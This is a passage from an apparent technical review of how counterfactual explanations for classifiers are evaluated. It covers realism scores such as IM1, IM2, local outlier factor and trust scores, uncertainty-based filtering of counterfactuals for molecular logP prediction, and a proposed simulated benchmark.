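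Average distances can hide failed searches if they leave out the people who got no advice. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) assigns a fixed maximum cost to anyone for whom no action works. Suppose the search succeeds for 90% of one group and 50% of another, and the average cost among those who received advice is 1 in both groups. With a maximum cost of 10, the groups' average costs are 1.9 and 5.5. The choice of maximum is arbitrary, so a lender should also publish the success rates.

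A lender might also look for the cause in its records. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (2024) searches for training examples that increase the difference between two groups' worst-case costs, which the lender could then inspect or remove. But it approximates cost by a difference in the model's scores, which would not reflect a shortage of data. Collecting more records from the smaller group addresses that problem more directly.

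### When to prefer the nearest one

An auditor who wants to know how easily a decision flips should use the exact nearest counterfactual. On the housing data, its average distance was 0.02, so changes totalling 2% of one feature's range were typically enough to change the predicted class. CONFEX-Tree's average distance of 0.21 would make the same network look about ten times harder to flip. An exact solver also proves that no closer valid point exists, which a constrained search cannot do.

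The nearest counterfactual also suits a person who was only just refused and can make a small change, such as borrowing £500 less, before the bank retrains its model. Sokol and colleagues accept that a model without uncertainty estimates may be good enough when little is at stake. A lender could also compute the nearest counterfactual for everyone and add a constraint only when the result lacks support. On the housing data, using the outlier test, about 31% of people would then have been asked to make a larger change.

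## How can one test whether a counterfactual is supported by the data?

Counterfactuals are easy to check in the loan example because its population is invented, with nine rejected applicants around (0, 0) for every approved one around (3, −0.5). The table describes four counterfactuals from different searches. The fourth column shows support, measured as the share of approved applicants whose profiles are at least as unusual as the counterfactual, meaning that the density of approved applicants is no higher at those profiles than at the counterfactual.

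| Search | Counterfactual | Model's probability of approval | Approved applicants at least as unusual | True chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest valid point | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 4% | 1% |
| Required probability of 0.9 | (2.10, 2.10) | 0.90 | 2% | 17% |
| Density condition | (2.09, −0.09) | 0.50 | 61% | 37% |
| Ensemble search | (4.0, 3.2) | 0.99 | 0.06% | 97% |

Data support and correctness need separate tests. The ensemble search found a point with almost no data support, where the model happens to be right because the true odds keep rising in that direction. The bank could not know this from its records. The density condition found a profile typical of approved applicants, yet the bank rejects most people who have it.

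With real data, the true density and the true label at an unobserved point are unknown. Every score in use is a proxy for one or the other, usually density.

### Scores from autoencoders

IM1, the realism score in Schut and colleagues' tests, is one of two that Van Looveren and Klaise proposed for a counterfactual $x'$. The other, IM2, also uses autoencoders. Let $\mathrm{AE}_{+}$ be an autoencoder trained only on the target class, $\mathrm{AE}_{0}$ one trained only on the factual's class, and $\mathrm{AE}$ one trained on all classes. Then

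$$\mathrm{IM1} = \frac{\lVert x' - \mathrm{AE}_{+}(x')\rVert^2}{\lVert x' - \mathrm{AE}_{0}(x')\rVert^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \mathrm{IM2} = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{AE}_{+}(x') - \mathrm{AE}(x')\rVert^2}{\lVert x'\rVert_1 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both. A low IM2 means that the target-class autoencoder rebuilds the counterfactual in much the same way as the general one.

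Schut and colleagues dropped IM2 after a check on handwritten digits. They trained the autoencoders on digits, then scored real digits of the target class, which are as good as a counterfactual can get, and random images from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. The two groups' IM1 scores differed significantly, but their IM2 scores did not. EMNIST characters consist of the same kinds of strokes as digits, so this test is harder than one with random noise, but it is fair because a bad counterfactual of a digit also looks like handwriting. Their formula for IM2 uses the autoencoder for the factual's class, while their text describes the one for the target class, so anyone repeating the check should try both.

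*DA-DGCEx* (2021) reports the opposite problem. In some of its digit images, the prototype search's result looks less realistic than the new method's and has a worse IM2, but a much better IM1. The evidence is a few images that the researchers picked and judged by eye while arguing for their own method. Still, they show that IM1 can rank two images in the wrong order even if it separates large groups on average.

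IM1 has two weaknesses that could explain this. It is a ratio, so it is close to 1 both when a counterfactual resembles both classes and when it resembles neither. It also depends on the starting class. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) shows two counterfactuals for a handwritten 1, a 7 and a 0, that look about equally realistic but have different IM1 scores. This is probably because an autoencoder trained on 1s reconstructs a 7 tolerably but a 0 badly, which makes the denominator larger for the 0.

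The same paper warns that a method can get a good IM2 score by removing information from the image. It recommends using IM2 together with FID, which compares a whole set of generated images with real ones, and an oracle score, which is the share of counterfactuals that a separate classifier also assigns to the target class. This advice is sensible when the scores agree, but it does not show which one to trust when they conflict.

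### Scores from distances and neighbours

The simplest score is the distance from the counterfactual $x'$ to the nearest real example, $\min_{x} d(x', x)$, which Sokol and colleagues use. This score favors methods that copy real examples. FACE returns real examples, so it scores a perfect 0 whenever it finds an answer, even if that example is an outlier or a data-entry error.

Altmeyer and colleagues avoid depending on a single odd neighbour by averaging over a sample $X_{+}$ of the target class:

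$$\text{implausibility}(x') = \frac{1}{|X_{+}|}\sum_{x \in X_{+}} d(x', x).$$

The average is also flawed because it favours the middle of the class even when no applicants are there. Suppose the approved applicants form two equal round clusters, with centres six units apart and a spread of one unit each. The average distance to an approved applicant is 3.67 from the centre of either cluster but only 3.17 from the empty point halfway between them.

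For the *local outlier factor*, let $N_k(x)$ be the $k$ data points nearest to $x$, and let $d_k(o)$ be the distance from a data point $o$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The local density at $x$ and the outlier factor are

$$\rho_k(x) = \Bigl[\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \max\bigl(d_k(o),\, d(x,o)\bigr)\Bigr]^{-1}, \qquad \mathrm{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(x)}.$$

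Because the factor compares a point only with its neighbours, a member of a small, spread-out group can still score as normal, which a single density threshold would not allow. But the score can become enormous when the data contain repeated records. If $o$ has many exact copies, its neighbours are at distance zero and its density is almost infinite, so any point nearby looks like an extreme outlier. This may be why the flow method of Wielopolski and colleagues scored about 65 million on the home-loan data.

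Laugel and colleagues test for a connection instead of closeness. A counterfactual passes if a path that never crosses the decision boundary links it to a real example of the target class. The algorithm samples points around the counterfactual and looks for a chain of short steps through them to a real example. Schut and colleagues rejected this test for images because the number of points required grows too fast with the number of features. Dividing each feature into ten steps gives 100 cells to fill for two features, but $10^{784}$ for the 784 pixels of a digit.

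They also doubted that it measures what people find realistic, and the loan model supports that doubt. A linear model approves everything on one side of a straight line, so a straight path within the approval region connects any two approved points. Every valid counterfactual therefore passes, including (4.0, 3.2) and (5, 5). The test detects isolated pockets of the target class, which a linear model cannot have, but not extrapolation.

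### When two scores pick different winners

Duell and Fan report both IM1 and implausibility for PSCE, their search for counterfactuals that stay valid when the model changes. These are the results on the breast-tumour data with a Bayesian neural network:

| Method | IM1 | Implausibility | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSCE | 1.55 | 5.76 | 87% |
| BayesCF | 1.20 | 7.20 | 78% |
| Schut search | 1.12 | 7.41 | 85% |
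| Wachter search | 0.83 | 6.94 | 99% |
| ROAR | 0.82 | 6.92 | 99% |

Of the five methods, PSCE is the best by average distance to the target class and the worst by IM1, although the paper's table prints its IM1 of 1.55 in bold, which marks the best method. The Wachter search, which isn't designed to produce realistic counterfactuals, scores better than the Schut search on both measures. PSCE's IM1 also varied a lot across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.24. With a dropout model instead of the Bayesian network, PSCE was best on both measures (0.69 and 5.63).

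The same results contain other conflicts that the paper does not discuss. Duell and Fan ran the Schut and Wachter searches on five data sets with two kinds of classifier each, for ten comparisons in total. IM1 and implausibility disagree about which search is more realistic in five of the ten. For example, on the spam data with a Bayesian network, the Schut search has better IM1 (0.91 against 1.19) but much worse implausibility (12.9 against 9.4). If both scores measured the same property well, they should agree far more often.

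Scores from different papers are even harder to compare, because each team trains its own autoencoders. On handwritten digits, the Schut search had an IM1 of 0.98 in the original paper, where an ordinary adversarial attack scored 1.11, and an IM1 of 1.23 in Duell and Fan's test. The classifiers differed too, so part of the gap between the two Schut scores may reflect a real difference in the counterfactuals, but a reader can't tell how much.

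### Scores that favour a method by construction

A method has an advantage on any score that resembles its own objective. Sokol and colleagues point out that a search that minimises a flawed distance looks good if the evaluation uses the same distance. Conversely, a search with a distance designed for its data will do badly on a benchmark that uses a generic one, even if its answers are better. In their own evaluation, all the scores except validity and sparsity depend on one generic distance function, so these scores penalise the version of their method that has no distance term.

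The same problem arises with other kinds of score, as it did for the flow method and QUCE. PSCE is a less obvious case. Its search rewards points that a variational autoencoder rates as likely, and IM1 then scores the results with other autoencoders trained on the same data. These probably make some of the same errors as the first, which may have helped PSCE get the best IM1 in nine of ten comparisons.

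Evaluation scores can influence the search indirectly if they are used for tuning. Sokol and colleagues tuned FACE, CLUE and their own method over 50 trials each, keeping the settings with the best average on the same six scores they later reported. They do not list Growing Spheres or DiCE among the tuned methods. Schut and colleagues tuned their own search on the digits but took the prototype method's settings from its documentation. Duell and Fan chose every method's settings by validity, which is fairer but doesn't help methods whose strength is realism.

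It helps to run the final check with a score unrelated to the one used in the search, as in Ali's test with two detectors that the search had never used. However, two different scores can still be related. For example, the local outlier factor and the distance to the nearest example both depend on how the features are scaled, so a poor choice of scale distorts both.

### Using uncertainty to judge a counterfactual

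Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, compared several measures that can evaluate a finished counterfactual from any method. Their preferred measure is the *trust score*, the distance from a point to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by its distance to the predicted class. A score above 1 means the point is closer to the predicted class than to any other. The trust score uses the class labels, which the local outlier factor ignores, and it doesn't need dropout layers or an ensemble of models.

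In one experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits classified pictures of clothing. Trust scores were significantly lower for the clothing, and the images that the local outlier factor flagged had a mean trust score of 0.97, against 1.32 for the rest. The network's own probability was much less useful, because the network often gave a shirt a probability of about 99% of being an 8. The average prediction over 100 dropout passes had a correlation of 0.78 with the trust score, so the two measures largely agree.

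Then they generated counterfactuals for digits that the network had misclassified, with three methods. One simply retrieves the nearest real image of another class.

- The retrieved images did best, with an average dropout probability of about 0.93.
- The prototype method's images were blurry, with an average probability of about 0.67 and a trust score of 0.98. They were thus slightly closer to some other class than to their target.
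- A search in the style of Wachter and colleagues gave images with almost the same trust scores as the misclassified originals, because it had hardly changed them.

Delaney and colleagues recommend checking whether an explanation is grounded in the training data with trust scores and, for neural networks, dropout. Their evidence supports both for catching gross failures. Their comparison of explanation methods is circular, though, since retrieving a training image is bound to do well on a score that measures distance to training images. They note that retrieval is often impractical, for example when images are poorly aligned.

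The trust score also cannot distinguish an empty region, where uncertainty is epistemic, from an ambiguous one, where it is aleatoric. Far from all the data, the distances to every class become nearly equal, so the score approaches 1. A point midway between two classes also scores 1.

### Is the predicted change correct?

All the scores so far measure whether a counterfactual resembles the data. *Truthfulness* is whether the predicted change in outcome is correct in the real world. Testing it requires an oracle, which returns the true outcome for any input, including invented ones. Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich (2026), in *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction Through Uncertainty Quantification*, found a task with such an oracle.

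The task is to predict a molecule's logP, which indicates how readily it dissolves in fat compared with water. The values in the data set of about 11,000 small molecules come from a standard algorithm rather than laboratory measurements, and the same algorithm can calculate the correct value for any altered molecule.

They found their counterfactuals by complete search. For each molecule, they generated every chemically valid variant made by adding, removing or replacing one atom or bond, predicted each variant's logP, and kept the ten with the largest predicted change. The search needs no gradients and can't get stuck in a local optimum, so it can't be the cause of bad results.

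Let $y$ be the true value for the original molecule and $\hat y$ the predicted one, with $y'$ and $\hat y'$ for the counterfactual. The errors are $\varepsilon = |y - \hat y|$ and $\varepsilon' = |y' - \hat y'|$. A counterfactual is truthful if the intervals $y \pm \varepsilon$ and $y' \pm \varepsilon'$ do not overlap, which is the same as

$$|y' - y| > \varepsilon + \varepsilon'.$$

The true change must exceed the two errors combined. This guarantees that the predicted change has the right direction, but not the right size. If the true change is 1, the predicted change can be anything between 0 and 2.

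Since nobody has an oracle in ordinary use, Teufel and colleagues asked whether one can filter out untruthful counterfactuals by their estimated uncertainty. They compared these estimators:

- **An ensemble** of three networks, each trained on a different random resample of the data. The spread of their predictions is the uncertainty.
- **Mean-variance estimation**, in which one network predicts a value and also a variance $\sigma^2$. Its loss is roughly $(y-\hat y)^2/\sigma^2 + \log \sigma^2$, so the network can discount an error by predicting a large variance, but the second term charges it for doing so.
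- **A combination**, an ensemble of three mean-variance networks.
- **SWAG**, which draws 50 sets of weights from a distribution fitted to the last stage of training.
- **Trust scores**, adapted to numerical outputs as the distance to the closest training molecule.

On ordinary test molecules, for one type of network, the combination's uncertainty had the strongest correlation with the actual error, at 0.64, compared with 0.51 for the ensemble and 0.48 for mean-variance estimation. Trust scores had a correlation of 0.07 or 0.20, depending on the distance measure, which contradicts the encouraging results of Delaney and colleagues. Teufel and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the difficulty of defining a distance between molecules, which seems right. Any bank that has to weigh a year in a job against £5,000 of income would face the same difficulty.

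To test the counterfactuals, they set the uncertainty threshold so that only the most certain 20% of ordinary test molecules would pass. The figures are averages of five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Estimator | Truthful before filtering | Gain from filtering, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers (control) | 95% | 0 (5) |
| Mean-variance estimation | 77% | 9 (5) |
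| Ensemble | 94% | 4 (5) |
| Combination | 95% | 5 (2) |

Filtering helped with all three real estimators, but only the combination's gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Even without a filter, an ensemble's counterfactuals were truthful 94% of the time, whereas those from the single mean-variance network reached only about 86% after filtering. A bank with a weak model would therefore gain more from improving its predictions than from screening its counterfactuals.

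The filter also discards many counterfactuals, which the table does not show. The proportion of truthful counterfactuals rose almost steadily as the threshold became stricter and reached 100% when only 5% of the counterfactuals were left. A chemist looking for a few reliable leads can accept that, but a rejected applicant wants an answer about her own case, and a filter this strict would usually leave her without one.

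In individual cases, the filter erred in both directions. For benzoic acid, it removed a variant with a rare bond between nitrogen and oxygen but kept an equally unusual variant for which the model's prediction was badly wrong. For aspirin, it removed a variant for which the prediction was accurate.

Another experiment tested molecules whose logP was more extreme than anything in the training data, similar to those a search for large changes produces. The ensemble's uncertainty ranked the errors even better than on ordinary molecules, but its estimates of their size were badly off. By one measure, they were less accurate than assigning the same average error to every molecule. The calibration had used ordinary molecules and did not carry over. A threshold chosen on ordinary data can therefore be too lenient or too strict for counterfactuals, a problem that conformal methods share.

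The task was also unusually easy, since the networks predict logP almost perfectly. Teufel and colleagues recommend that future work use harder properties, where more of the unfiltered counterfactuals would be wrong. On other molecular data sets, they checked whether uncertainty predicts error but did not test counterfactuals. Uncertainty predicted error best for a property that comes from precise simulations and worst for one with noisy laboratory measurements.

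### Asking people

Schut and colleagues accept that human judgement gives the most direct evidence of whether a counterfactual makes sense to people, but they did not use it because it is slow and cannot be repeated at every stage of tuning. Dhurandhar and colleagues had subject experts assess their explanations by hand. Delaney and colleagues end by calling for user tests to find out what people consider out of the ordinary and which automatic score comes closest to their judgement.

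Two papers from 2022 address the question indirectly. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* examines how explanations made by people differ from those made by machines, and *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* uses counterfactuals to explain why a model is more or less confident. CLUE's user study also concerned a model's certainty. A direct test would give one group the nearest counterfactual and another a well-supported one for the same decision, then compare what the groups understood and did. None of these three studies did this.

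Trust would be a poor measure in such a test. Delaney and colleagues cite a study in which people agreed more often with a model's prediction when they also saw its uncertainty. Agreement is only a benefit if the model is right, and a realistic counterfactual may raise it just as much when the model is wrong. It would be better to test whether people can predict the model's next decision and notice when it is making a mistake. Sokol and colleagues add that information about uncertainty is an extra burden for readers without technical training, so even a better counterfactual could explain the decision less well to them.

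### Digits, tumours and small tables

These tests cover a narrow range of data. Schut and colleagues used two tabular datasets, with only 569 tumours and 506 Boston suburbs, and noted that they could not find a benchmark the field consistently uses. Duell and Fan added spam, German credit records and chest X-rays, but the X-rays are only 28 pixels wide, and each run covered 100 test cases. Delaney and colleagues used images of digits and clothing, also 28 pixels wide.

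Digit images are popular for these tests because anyone can see whether a 4 looks like a 4. It is hard to tell at a glance whether a row of 23 loan features describes a plausible person, so readers can check the results for themselves only on a task where nobody needs advice. For tabular data, Sokol and colleagues used only continuous features, which left out occupation, marital status and other categories where impossible combinations often arise.

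None of these tests use language models, and neither do those of Altmeyer and colleagues or Bilkhoo and colleagues. Text would raise new difficulties, because a word can't be changed by 0.2 as a pixel can. It would also make checking easier, because a person could estimate both unknown quantities by reading an altered loan letter or medical note and judging whether someone might have written it and which label it deserves.

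### What a better test would look like

A better test would use simulated data, as in the table that opened this section, but with realistic complications. It could work as follows:

1. **Write down the population.** Choose a density for each class and a true probability for each label, with dependent features, overlapping classes and some small groups. The generator should not resemble a model that any of the competing methods uses, as it did in the test of CLUE.
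2. **Draw training sets of several sizes**, such as 200, 2,000 and 20,000 records. A good method should become more cautious as records grow scarce.
3. **Tune every method equally.** Each gets the same number of trials on a second simulated population, with the criterion fixed in advance.
4. **Score each counterfactual with the true quantities.** One is the true probability of the target class, $p(y^{+} \mid x')$. The other is the support measure from the loan table,
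$$S(x') = P\bigl(p(X \mid y^{+}) \le p(x' \mid y^{+})\bigr),$$
where $X$ is a random member of the target class. Neither uses a classifier, an autoencoder or a distance.
5. **Count everyone.** Report the share of people for whom a method found no valid counterfactual within a set time, and compare distances only among people for whom every method found one. Include the exact nearest counterfactual as a baseline wherever a solver can find it.

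A higher $S$ is not always better, because real members of the class have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If nearly all of a method's counterfactuals score above 0.95, the method is probably returning average profiles instead of realistic ones. The test should therefore compare the distribution of the counterfactuals' scores with that of real class members.

Simulations, where the truth is known, can show which methods fail, but not how often those failures occur in real populations. A lender could collect some evidence by checking how many rejected applicants who later reapply have reached the recommended profile, and how many of those repay their loans. People who make the change are probably more determined than those who don't, so the results would tend to overstate how well the advice works for everyone else.
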